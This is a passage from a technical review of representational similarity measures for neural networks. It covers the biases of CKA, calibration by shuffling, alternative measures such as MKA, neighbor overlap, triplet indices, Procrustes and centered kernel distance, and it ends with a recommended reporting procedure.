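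The two groups also disagree about debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration lowered its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01, while Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06 in any family. The second result is easier to understand, because debiased CKA already averages zero for unrelated layers and its threshold should also be close to zero with 1,024 inputs, so calibration should have little to subtract.

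Feature scaling had an even larger effect than calibration in one comparison. Huh and colleagues limit extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1. With this procedure, the CKA trend at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models was 0.70, after subtracting the average shuffled score. When Shi and colleagues skipped the limit, the trend was −1.00. The nearest-neighbor trend also reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92. A few very large activations may be responsible, as in the language models where 1 percent of neurons determined which layers matched. Anyone who cites these trends as evidence for or against convergence therefore needs to say how extreme activations were treated.

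Another objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis comes from You and colleagues. They found that larger models also agree more on the network of links that connects all the inputs with the shortest total distance, and they interpret this as convergence beyond local neighborhoods. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links two models share join an input to its nearest neighbor, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.

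The nearest-neighbor evidence also depends on sample size. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026) found that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger sets of inputs if the number of neighbors stays fixed. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the typical overlap of the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.091 with 256 inputs to 0.0085 with 16,384. The chance level fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to a change of scale, since with more inputs the ten nearest neighbors are closer and the measure depends on finer distinctions.

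Isola and Cheung, who proposed the hypothesis in a 2024 paper with Huh, have since changed how they measure similarity. Their study of generated tokens uses debiased CKA as its main measure, because biased CKA can be high for unrelated representations.

### What shuffling cannot correct

Null calibration tests whether the correct pairing of inputs gives a higher score than a random pairing, but a high calibrated score can still have an uninteresting cause.

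A shared outlier is one such cause. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, moving one input far from the rest in two unrelated layers raised biased CKA from 0.25 to 0.93. The outlier concentrates the variance in one direction, which lowers the participation ratio from 25 to about 6 and the chance score from 0.25 to 0.06. Calibration would therefore subtract less, and the score would stay above 0.9. Only one shuffle in 100 pairs the outlier in one layer with the outlier in the other, so the p-value would be about 0.01.

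The test is correct here, because the layers do share their response to that input, but the result gives no information about the other 99 inputs. Debiasing helps only against a single outlier. If one pair of inputs dominates both Gram matrices, debiased CKA is still close to 1, and a random shuffle has only a 1 in 4,950 chance of reproducing the match.

Calibration also does not remove similarity that comes directly from the inputs, such as the similarity between the early layers of trained and untrained image networks. Comparing against untrained networks would help separate this similarity from similarity that results from training.

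Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but successive moments in a recording are not, nor are tokens from the same text. Two sets of activations can look similar simply because both drift slowly during a recording. An unrestricted shuffle destroys the drift, which makes the real score look exceptional.

*The Platonic Brain* (2026), a study of models trained on EEG recordings, uses a stricter comparison that shifts one sequence in time relative to the other and wraps the end around to the beginning. This breaks the correct pairing but keeps almost all of the order in time. There are only as many shifts as segments in the recording, so it is possible to try every one. For inputs that come in groups, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling only in ways that preserve the groups.

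Xiong and colleagues add that finding the right zero point does not correct the bias from a limited sample of neurons. With plenty of images, the chance score would be close to zero, so two recordings of 25 neurons each from the same brain region would still score about 0.51 after calibration.

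## Measures and procedures proposed as more reliable

Debiasing and shuffling correct CKA's chance level, but they don't reduce the influence of high-variance directions and extreme inputs. To limit that influence, some researchers change the activations before computing CKA, and others use a different measure. Every option has a drawback, and no measure did best on all parts of the broadest benchmark.

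### Rescaling inputs or neurons

The cosine kernel prevents an input from dominating the score just because its activation vector is very long. But a group of such inputs whose vectors all point the same way can still raise the score, and the kernel discards differences in length even when they matter to the network.

An analyst should subtract each neuron's mean before scaling the vectors to unit length. Suppose one neuron is near 180 for every token, as in XLNet's final layer, while the other 767 vary by about 0.8. All the vectors then have nearly the same length, so scaling barely changes their relative lengths, and centering the Gram matrix afterward gives almost exactly the linear kernel, up to a constant factor. If a token's other activations were five times as large as usual, they would still be about 4.3 times as large after scaling.

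Standardizing neurons keeps those with high variance from dominating the score, but it makes the score depend on the choice of axes and gives a neuron that carries only noise as much weight as any other. It also discards the learned scales that helped linear CKA find the matching sublayer in the Transformer test by Kornblith and colleagues.

Whitening rotates a layer's activations onto their principal components and gives each component equal variance, so no component can dominate and the choice of axes doesn't matter. But whitening also brings back the problem that led Kornblith and colleagues to propose CKA.

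A whitened layer with $d$ neurons has $d$ equally strong directions, so its participation ratio is $d$, the highest possible value. By the chance formula from the previous section, two unrelated whitened layers with $n$ inputs have an average CKA of

$$\frac{d}{n-1}$$

With 100 inputs, this is 0.10 for 10 neurons, 0.51 for 50 neurons and 1 for 99 neurons. Whitening a layer with 99 independent neurons places all 100 inputs at equal distances from one another, whatever the network computed. All such layers have the same Gram matrix, so every pair of them scores 1.

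Debiasing doesn't help here. The off-diagonal entries of that shared Gram matrix are all equal, so debiased HSIC is zero even between a layer and itself, and debiased CKA is 0/0.

Whitening is safer when inputs far outnumber neurons. For whitened layers of equal width, CKA is the average squared canonical correlation. This score beat linear CKA at three of the four positions in the Transformer test, which used 75,804 tokens. With fewer inputs, the calculation can fail. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, found that methods based on canonical correlation gave erratic results, most often when there were about as many inputs as neurons.

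### Trimming extremes and trying several bandwidths

Removing extreme inputs or neurons is a good way to test whether they determine the score. But the cutoff is arbitrary, and the network may use what the analyst removes, so a trimmed score is most useful alongside the full score.

Capping extreme values keeps all the inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) caps them at the 95th percentile, following earlier work on whether models converge. Such a cap can itself determine the conclusion, as it did for the BLOOMZ models in Shi and colleagues' tests.

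Varying the RBF bandwidth shows whether a result depends on the distance scale. In the Transformer test, σ = 0.4 was the best of three bandwidths at three of the four positions, and σ = 0.8 was best at the other. Reporting only the best of several bandwidths tends to overstate the result. Narrow bandwidths also require a shuffled baseline, because biased RBF CKA approaches 1 for almost any two layers when the bandwidth is narrow.

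### A separate bandwidth for every input

Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, replace the single bandwidth with one for each input. They assume that activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. Their measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), takes its kernel from UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions.

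1. For each input $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbors. All other inputs get a similarity of 0.
2. Subtract the distance to the nearest neighbor, $r_i$, from the distance $d_{ij}$ to each neighbor $j$. The nearest neighbor then always has a similarity of 1.
3. Let similarity fall exponentially with the remaining distance, at a rate set by a scale $s_i$:

$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-r_i}{s_i}\right)$$

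4. Choose $s_i$ so that the similarities in row $i$ add up to a total $S$ that is the same for every input.

The scale is therefore wider where inputs are sparser. An isolated outlier has little influence because it is rarely among other inputs' neighbors and its row has the same total as every other row.

The resulting table is not symmetric, since $j$ can be a neighbor of $i$ without the reverse being true. MKA subtracts only the row means and then takes the cosine between the two tables. Because every row has the same total, this simplifies to

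$$\mathrm{MKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}-S^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2-S^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2-S^2}}$$

MKA has no bandwidth to set, but the analyst must choose $k$ and a way to measure distance.

Islam and colleagues tested MKA on shapes with a known structure. In one test, they placed 500 points on five concentric rings and merged the rings one at a time. Similarity to the original should fall with each merger. RBF CKA at σ = 1 did not track this decline, while MKA ordered the stages correctly at every $k$ they tried. A simpler variant called kCKA, which keeps the RBF kernel but uses only the nearest neighbors, succeeded only for small $k$.

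In a repeat of Davari and colleagues' experiment of moving two clouds of points apart, CKA fell as the clouds separated, but MKA settled at a higher value. In a ResNet-50, the block structure was weaker under MKA than under CKA and disappeared in the later layers.

These results favor MKA if similarity means having the same neighbors. Detecting a change in the overall arrangement, or a strong component that several layers share, requires a different measure.

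Islam and colleagues used the biased estimator of CKA, so some of CKA's rise with dimension in their tests would disappear after debiasing. They left linear CKA out of the main comparison because Alvarez had proved that it matches RBF CKA at wide bandwidths, but that theorem doesn't guarantee a match at σ = 1.

On the image networks of the ReSi benchmark, MKA had the best average rank, slightly ahead of kCKA. CKA clearly did best on the two language models. On graph networks, MKA, kCKA and RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth had the same median rank. Islam and colleagues also report that kCKA did better than MKA in many cases, so much of the benefit may come simply from ignoring distant inputs.

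### Counting shared neighbors

The mutual nearest-neighbor score ignores distances altogether once it has found the neighbors. Huh and colleagues used it as their main measure of convergence. Let $N_k^X(i)$ be the set of input $i$'s $k$ nearest neighbors in representation $X$, and let $m_i$ be the number of inputs that appear in both $N_k^X(i)$ and $N_k^Y(i)$. The score is

$$\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_n}{nk}$$

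A score of 0.3 with $k=10$ means the two layers share an average of three of each input's ten nearest neighbors. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that the chance level is $k/(n-1)$.

Centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA) is a hybrid of this score and CKA. It centers both Gram matrices but uses only the entries for pairs that are neighbors in both representations. Writing $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ for the centered matrices,

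$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}},\qquad A(K,L)=\sum_{\substack{j\in N_k^X(i)\\ j\in N_k^Y(i)}}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}$$

As $k$ approaches the number of inputs, CKNNA approaches a version of CKA without the diagonal. Soares and colleagues define CKNNA with neighbor selection before centering, which gives different values than centering first, so a paper should state the order it uses.

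The choice of $k$ affects both scores. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports that CKNNA rose steadily with $k$, but the ranking of the models barely changed. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) varied $k$ from 1 to 50 in a related measure, and the direction of its main finding never changed. Wang and colleagues caution that the mutual nearest-neighbor score is sensitive to sampling noise when there are few inputs.

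An input's near neighbors also depend on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA. They used the same 1,024 captioned pictures as queries each time but searched for neighbors in larger and larger collections.

| Collection searched | Overlap, $k=1$ | Overlap, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

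As the collection grew, the overlap stayed stable when $k$ was kept at 1 percent of the collection. It also stayed stable at a fixed $k$ when both models used the same kind of data, so a larger collection doesn't always lower the overlap.

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbor may not be very similar to it. In OpenLLaMA's embeddings, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbor was 0.50 among 1,024 captions and 0.76 among a million. Koepke and colleagues conclude that comparing ten neighbors out of 1,024 measures agreement on broad categories. On this view, the neighbor overlap that remained after null calibration and the CKA trend that mostly vanished both reflect the same coarse structure.

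The overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so overlap above chance is not evidence that models are converging on a single representation. That seems right, though an overlap this far above chance does show that the models share some fine structure.

Neighbor measures can also miss large changes in how the data are arranged. Soares and colleagues give an example with three tight clusters, the third much closer to the first than to the second. If the third cluster moves next to the second, every input keeps the same nearest neighbors, all within its own cluster, so the mutual nearest-neighbor score and CKNNA both stay at 1.

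Outliers can also damage these scores if the analyst picks neighbors by dot product. An input with a very long activation vector has a large dot product with many others and can displace their true neighbors. When Soares and colleagues moved 2 percent of the inputs far away, both measures fell almost to zero with dot product but stayed near 1 with ordinary distance. Koepke and colleagues avoid this problem by first scaling the vectors to length 1, which makes the dot product and distance rankings essentially the same.

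### Comparing only the order of distances

Soares and colleagues propose two measures that use the order of distances at every scale. The triplet similarity index (TSI) is the share of randomly chosen input triplets for which the two representations agree on whether the second or third input is closer to the first. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) uses four inputs and compares the distance between one pair with the distance between the other pair.

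If ties are negligible, two unrelated representations have an expected score of 0.5 on either index, regardless of the number of inputs or neurons. Without ties, TSI equals 1 exactly when the mutual nearest-neighbor score is 1 for every $k$ from 1 to $n-2$.

Outliers can affect only the comparisons that include them. If 20 of 1,000 inputs move, the share of triplets left untouched is

$$\frac{980\times979\times978}{1000\times999\times998}\approx0.94$$

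When 2 percent of the points in a representation are moved, the TSI between the original and the altered copy can't fall below 0.94, and the QSI can't fall below 0.92. Soares and colleagues tested this on 1,000 artificial points and on a vision transformer's activations for 10,000 images. As the moved points got farther away, CKA fell almost to zero, while TSI and QSI stayed near their minimums.

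The indices also take little computation to estimate. About 18,400 random triplets are enough to estimate TSI to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, regardless of the number of inputs. This margin covers only the error from sampling triplets, and the error from having a limited set of inputs can be larger. For 1,000 inputs, Soares and colleagues prove only that TSI is within about 0.07 of its value for unlimited inputs, with 95 percent confidence. Their bound is conservative, but 0.07 is also the difference between chance and 0.57, a score they use as an example.

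Neither index changes if the distances change but their order stays the same. Soares and colleagues show that QSI can reflect a change that TSI does not, using points at 0, 1, $D$ and $D+2$, where $D$ is large. Moving the last point to $D+1$ leaves TSI at 1 but lowers QSI to 1/3. Moving it to $D+1.01$ instead would leave both at 1, because the order of the distances would stay the same.

Soares and colleagues also compared image and label representations in three sizes of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. TSI and QSI rose with the model's accuracy, but CKA fell between the medium and large versions. They attribute the fall to the large model's greater width (768 dimensions instead of 512). This explanation is doubtful because their debiased CKA estimator largely removes the effect of width, and because greater width would raise biased CKA. It also isn't certain that the more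 accurate model should score higher.

### Orthogonal Procrustes

The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart two centered representations $X$ and $Y$ remain after one is rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible. For layers of equal width, it is the smallest value of $\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F$ over all rotations and reflections $Q$. A layer with fewer neurons can be padded with zeros. The cosine between $X$ and $YQ$ at the best $Q$ gives a similarity score between 0 and 1.

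The difference from CKA is clearest in the singular values of $Y^\top X$, written $c_1, c_2, \dots$. Each measures how strongly the two layers vary together along a pair of matched directions. Then

$$\mathrm{Procrustes}=\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{lin}}=\frac{\sum_i c_i^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

CKA squares the singular values, but Procrustes does not. A shared component with ten times as much variance as another in both layers therefore counts ten times as much in Procrustes and 100 times as much in CKA.

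For example, in the layers with 1,000 features, one feature has variance 100 and the others have variance 1. The QSI values below assume normally distributed features, and all values assume an unlimited number of inputs.

| What the layers share | Linear CKA | Procrustes | QSI (chance 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the strong feature only | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| the 999 weak features only | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.58 |

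In this example, the Procrustes score equals the share of variance the layers have in common. QSI gives more weight to the strong feature because that feature causes most of the differences between distances. Using only the order of distances therefore limits the influence of extreme inputs much better than it limits the influence of large dimensions.

Procrustes is also less sensitive to a single extreme input. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25, moving one input by 45 times the typical length lowered CKA to 0.70, while the Procrustes score would be about 0.91. At 100 times the typical length, CKA is 0.20 and the Procrustes score is about 0.71.

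Procrustes gives weak components more weight than CKA does, so it also picks up more noise. For two unrelated layers, each with $d$ independent neurons of equal variance measured on $n$ inputs, Procrustes has a chance score of about $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$ when $d$ is much smaller than $n$. With 100 neurons and 10,000 inputs, this is 0.085, compared with 0.01 for biased CKA. Shuffling can estimate this chance level, but Xiong and colleagues prove that the squared Procrustes distance, like CKA, has no unbiased estimator.

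### Centered kernel distance

Xiong and colleagues study the centered kernel distance (CKD), which does have an unbiased estimator once it is squared. They divide each Gram matrix by the number of neurons and then measure how far apart the centered matrices are. With the HSIC notation from the first section,

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=s_{KK}+s_{LL}-2s_{KL}$$

CKD is a sum of three terms and needs no ratio, so unbiased estimates of the terms give an unbiased estimate of CKD. Xiong and colleagues estimate each term with the corrections from the previous section, which leave out comparisons of an input or a neuron with itself.

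They also prove a limit on the estimate's variance, which is its average squared error. For $n$ inputs and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ recorded neurons,

$$\mathrm{Var}\le C\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\right),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1n+\frac1{N_X}+\frac1{N_Y}$$

The rate doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions, so comparing responses to natural images doesn't necessarily require vastly more data than comparing responses to simple patterns.

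The formula also helps in planning an experiment. With 1,000 images and 100 neurons from each of two brains, ε is 0.021. Using ten times as many images would lower it only to 0.0201, but using ten times as many neurons would lower it to 0.003. Xiong and colleagues recommend using similar numbers of images and neurons if the two cost about the same. Their results on random networks, trained image networks and recordings from two monkeys' visual areas broadly followed the predicted pattern.

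The constant $C$ grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the neurons' activations at the most extreme input, so the guarantee may be very weak for networks with massive activations. CKD uses the same overlap as CKA, so it gives large components and outliers as much weight as CKA does.

CKD also depends on the overall scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in a copy of a layer multiplies its Gram matrix by 4, so the squared distance from the original becomes $9s_{KK}$, although CKA is still 1. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on scale may be undesirable. They say they are not claiming that CKD is better than other measures, and they recommend using several together.

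### No measure won throughout

The *ReSi* benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues compares 24 measures on six tests.

- Do models with different accuracy have less similar representations?
- Do models that make different predictions?
- Can the measure separate models trained on correct labels from models trained on partly or fully random ones?
- Can it separate models that rely to different degrees on an artificial shortcut, which reveals the label?
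- Can it separate models trained with different amounts of data augmentation, such as altered copies of the training examples?
- Does similarity fall as layers get farther apart?

The table gives the results for a BERT model on movie reviews. The first two tests and the last use rank correlations. The other three measure how well a score separates groups of five models each, where 1 is perfect separation.

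| Test | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | Best of the 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Predictions | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Shortcut | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Layer distance | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Jaccard similarity is closely related to the mutual nearest-neighbor score. It divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of inputs that are neighbors in either representation. Its results here range from joint best on the shortcut test to far behind on the random-label test.

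No measure was best on more than two of these six tests. The best measure on the random-labels test, a cosine similarity computed after alignment, scored only 0.02 on the accuracy test. Based on the whole benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues suggest CKA or distance correlation for language models, Jaccard similarity for vision models and neighbor-based measures for graph networks. They recommend that researchers who care about one property choose a measure by its results on the test for that property.

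In most of their tests, Klabunde and colleagues used only each model's last hidden layer, so their results don't settle which measure is best for earlier layers.

### Which measure helps with which failure

The table combines the published tests with the calculations above. "Chance level" refers to the score of unrelated layers.

| Measure | A few extreme inputs | A few large dimensions | Setting to choose | Chance level | What it gives up |
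|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased linear CKA | helps with one, not a group | no help | none | 0 on average | scores can be negative |
| CKA, cosine kernel | limits their length | little help | none | as for CKA | differences in length |
| CKA, standardized neurons | helps in some cases | helps | none | as for CKA | invariance to rotation |
| CKA, whitened | helps | helps | none | rises to 1 in wide layers | differences in variance |
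| MKA | helps | little help | $k$ | low in tests | overall arrangement |
| Mutual neighbors, CKNNA | help, if based on distance | little help | $k$ | $k/(n-1)$ for mutual neighbors | overall arrangement |
| TSI, QSI | limited by a proven bound | some help | none | 0.5 | sizes of distances |
| Procrustes | some help | helps | none | often higher than CKA's | an unbiased estimator |
| CKD | no help | no help | none | no fixed value | invariance to scale |

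### A reporting procedure

1. State the claim and choose the measure to fit it. The *ReSi* results show that a measure can do well on one property and fail on another. For a claim about overall arrangement, a neighbor score is not enough.
2. Report the number of inputs and neurons, which tokens the comparison includes, and any pooling, centering, scaling or capping. In RoBERTa, comparing only the first token made one layer's similarity nearly zero because that token's starting vector was the same for every text.
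3. Check whether a few inputs or neurons dominate. Report the share of variance in the first principal component, then repeat the analysis without the most extreme inputs and, separately, without the most extreme neurons. This check exposed the block structure's dependence on a few images and the Qwen models' dependence on 1 percent of their neurons.
4. Use debiased CKA and compare it with shuffled scores. Debiasing alone removed the apparent similarity between image networks and MEG recordings. If the reported score is the highest over many layer pairs, apply the same selection to the shuffled data, and also report fixed layer pairs, because calibrating the maximum can hide a trend.
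5. If the claim is that the kernel doesn't matter, show several bandwidths, including some below the median distance. Linear and RBF CKA often agree at σ = 1 or above even when they differ at narrower bandwidths.
6. Add a measure with a different weighting, such as Procrustes, and vary $k$ in any neighbor score. In the monkey recordings, a high CKA could occur with a much lower Procrustes score. With $k$ fixed at 10, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew.
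7. Test claims about function directly, by training a classifier on the layer or deleting the layer. BERT's last layer lost more than half of its advantage over chance on a sentiment task before linear CKA detected the damage.
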